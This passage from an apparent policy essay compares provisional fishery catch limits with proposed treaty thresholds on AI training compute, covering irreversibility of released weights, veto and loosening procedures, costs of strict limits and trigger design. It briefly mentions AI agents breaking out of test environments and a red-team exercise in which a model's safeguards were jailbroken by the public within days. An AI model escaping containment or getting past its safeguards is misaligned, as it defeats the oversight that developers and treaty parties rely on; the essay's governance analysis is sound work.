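| Reversal | Number | Examples |
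|---|---|---|
| Possible | 4 | Chip owners evade monitoring; States refuse inspection |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread to places nobody tracks; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Training becomes more efficient; a developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

If the parties set the threshold too high and a developer trains a dangerous model, lowering the threshold afterwards does not remove the model. The model is a file, and anyone with a copy can make another. Barnett puts the size of the best openly available models at about one terabyte. Training a dangerous model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Even if a company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival State.

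This objection is stronger than any from the fisheries record. Barnett says it may be impossible to know when governments are about to pass the point of no return, and concludes that they should be conservative now. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to start with a strict value rather than wait for better tests, since there would be no limit in the meantime. It also rules out finding the right level by exceeding it, which is how the fishing industry has often found the top of the surplus curve.

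If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it after a test comes back worse than expected. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The clause could therefore require a larger safety margin for models whose weights a developer plans to publish. Models kept on the developer's servers would still need some margin, because thieves might copy the weights and because agents have already broken out of test environments, as in the Hugging Face attack.

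### Evidence or pressure

Like fishing fleets, AI developers have more reason to challenge limits that are too strict than ones that are too loose. They also have much more money than fleets do, and they can often revise their own thresholds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for loosening a limit, whatever its purpose. He also expects pressure from the other side. If a treaty allowed loosening only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause one.

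Scher and colleagues consider their draft resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, because the United States and China would both have to agree. That requirement does prevent either country from raising the thresholds alone. But if training efficiency triples every year, a fixed threshold would allow three times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Either country could then loosen the limit in practice by blocking a reduction.

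The draft's procedure for urgent changes has the same weakness. The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and each council member has a veto. A country that wanted to train a model just above the new threshold would only have to wait a month. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training. If the restriction worked, the threshold would stay meaningful for longer, but this would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce because a new training method may be written down only in one researcher's notes.

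Automatic adjustment would weaken the veto. The parties could agree to lower the trigger each year by the best estimate of efficiency gains, and a country that thought this too strict would have to produce evidence and persuade the others. The formula for the skipjack target works in a similar way. Somebody would still have to estimate the efficiency gains, and the parties would argue about the estimate, but that would be easier to settle than an argument about whether to act.

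### What a limit costs when it is too tight

Everything so far favours a strict start, but strictness has drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list several for their own draft. It would forgo useful AI abilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. The limit would also stop fairly ordinary work. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, several times the permitted amount.

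Suppose that unrestricted AI would add two percentage points a year to economic growth, and a limit prevented all of that extra growth for five years. Output at the end would be about 9% lower. The economy might recover some of this loss after the limit was lifted, but a patient who died because a drug came five years late would not benefit. The harm from limiting a fishery is milder, because managers can raise the catch later.

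An overly strict limit can also defeat its own purpose by driving members out of an agreement. Finke assumes that some States with modest AI industries would not join. If members give up a great deal while these outsiders catch up, the members have a reason to leave. Finke's draft conditions therefore let a State withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a large data centre. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice and would require the departing State to give up its large AI chip clusters, under supervision, or make them permanently inoperable. These terms are safer for the remaining members but give States more reason not to join.

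How strict a starting threshold should be depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no other field would accept such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most of the rest presumably gave less. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably start with a threshold that only triggers testing and safeguards, and reserve a ban for abilities that evaluators have observed.

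A provisional threshold may trigger a halt, stronger security or just a report to the regulator, and a false alarm does less harm when the consequence is milder. The parties could therefore accommodate both views in the same clause by setting a low threshold for reporting and testing and a higher one for a ban. Several proposals already have two tiers. The tiers are a factor of 100 apart in both the strict draft by Scher and colleagues and the looser ones by Miotti and Aguirre.

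### Designing an international trigger

The table compares paragraph 6 with two of the proposals for an international limit on training compute.

| Question | Annex II, paragraph 6 | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit expire? | No | No; the parties hold a review conference every three years | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who revises it? | States, acting through regional fisheries bodies | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
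| Is loosening harder than tightening? | The paragraph makes no difference | Officials can make urgent changes at once, but only for 30 days | Loosening needs agreed conditions on preparedness for AI risks |
| What if testing stalls? | The provisional value stays | The limit stays, and a developer that withholds data may lose permission to train | The parties may extend the agreement or end it |

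Finke's proposal is closest in spirit to paragraph 6. The limit applies from the start, and the parties use the first five years to work out when they could safely relax it. He took the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which States committed to research before they knew what cuts to make. That convention imposed no binding cuts in its first stage, and Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that.

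**Expiry.** A fixed end date forces a decision, and the fisheries annex has no such date. Finke rates an end date as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but a poor guide to whether the risk has fallen. He also warns that companies confident of the date could spend the last year preparing larger runs. None of the treaties he surveyed, which include the main nuclear and environmental ones, set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. It seems better to let only the threshold expire, leaving the duty and the agreement in force. If nobody confirmed the threshold by its review date, it would automatically be cut, by at least threefold if reviews were yearly.

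Whoever revises a threshold has to decide quickly, because AI ability may double in four months. Numbers in US fishery plans can get stuck when changing them takes a formal amendment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, keeps its best-guess numbers in the treaty text for clarity, but notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime leaves such numbers to separate agreements with each country. Separate documents are better for a threshold meant to change every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend regular meetings of an expert panel, and point to the European Commission's power to update the EU's compute threshold without full approval by Parliament.

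Experts might also be too strict or too lax for the governments that appoint them, so some political control is unavoidable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows a compromise from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, under which regulators can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast. The AI version would use a published index of how fast the leading models are improving. Safety margins would become stricter when the index rose and looser in calmer periods. A coordinator would make the final decisions but would have to justify each one publicly against the index. The paper also argues that companies would find it harder to time their releases around a threshold that moves.

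The public index is a good idea, but relaxing requirements in calm periods fits banks better than AI. In a recession, the economy needs banks to lend, so regulators have a reason to release the capital. When AI progress slows, existing models are still as capable as before, so the index would need to measure the level of capability as well as its growth.

US fisheries scientists would place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lower a reference point after a decline. That rule makes even more sense for loosening AI thresholds, because some AI errors are permanent. Tests can easily give false comfort, as in a case Finke describes. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none got it to do so on all ten test questions. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. Treaty members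 who had loosened a limit after the first result would have had to tighten it again within a week.

Loosening could therefore require outside evaluators, a second round of tests by people who had no part in the first, and results whose upper estimate is below the threshold. Tightening could require only one credible warning, but that leaves room for abuse. Finke assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a government that trails has a reason to tighten the limit before the leader's next run. A tightening proposed by the neutral technical body, which lasts unless both countries reject it, would be harder to abuse than one that either country could impose. This procedure would also reverse the 30-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

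If testing stalls, leaving a provisional value in place, as paragraph 6 does, would in effect loosen an AI threshold, because efficiency keeps rising. The yearly cut described above also addresses this, and it gives developers a reason to pay for the tests that could stop it. But if the public testing body lacked money or access, companies would face cuts they could not contest. Scher and colleagues would require the developer to show inspectors its training code and data before starting a run. The treaty could also set the testing body a deadline, after which an independent evaluator accepted by both sides could do the tests.
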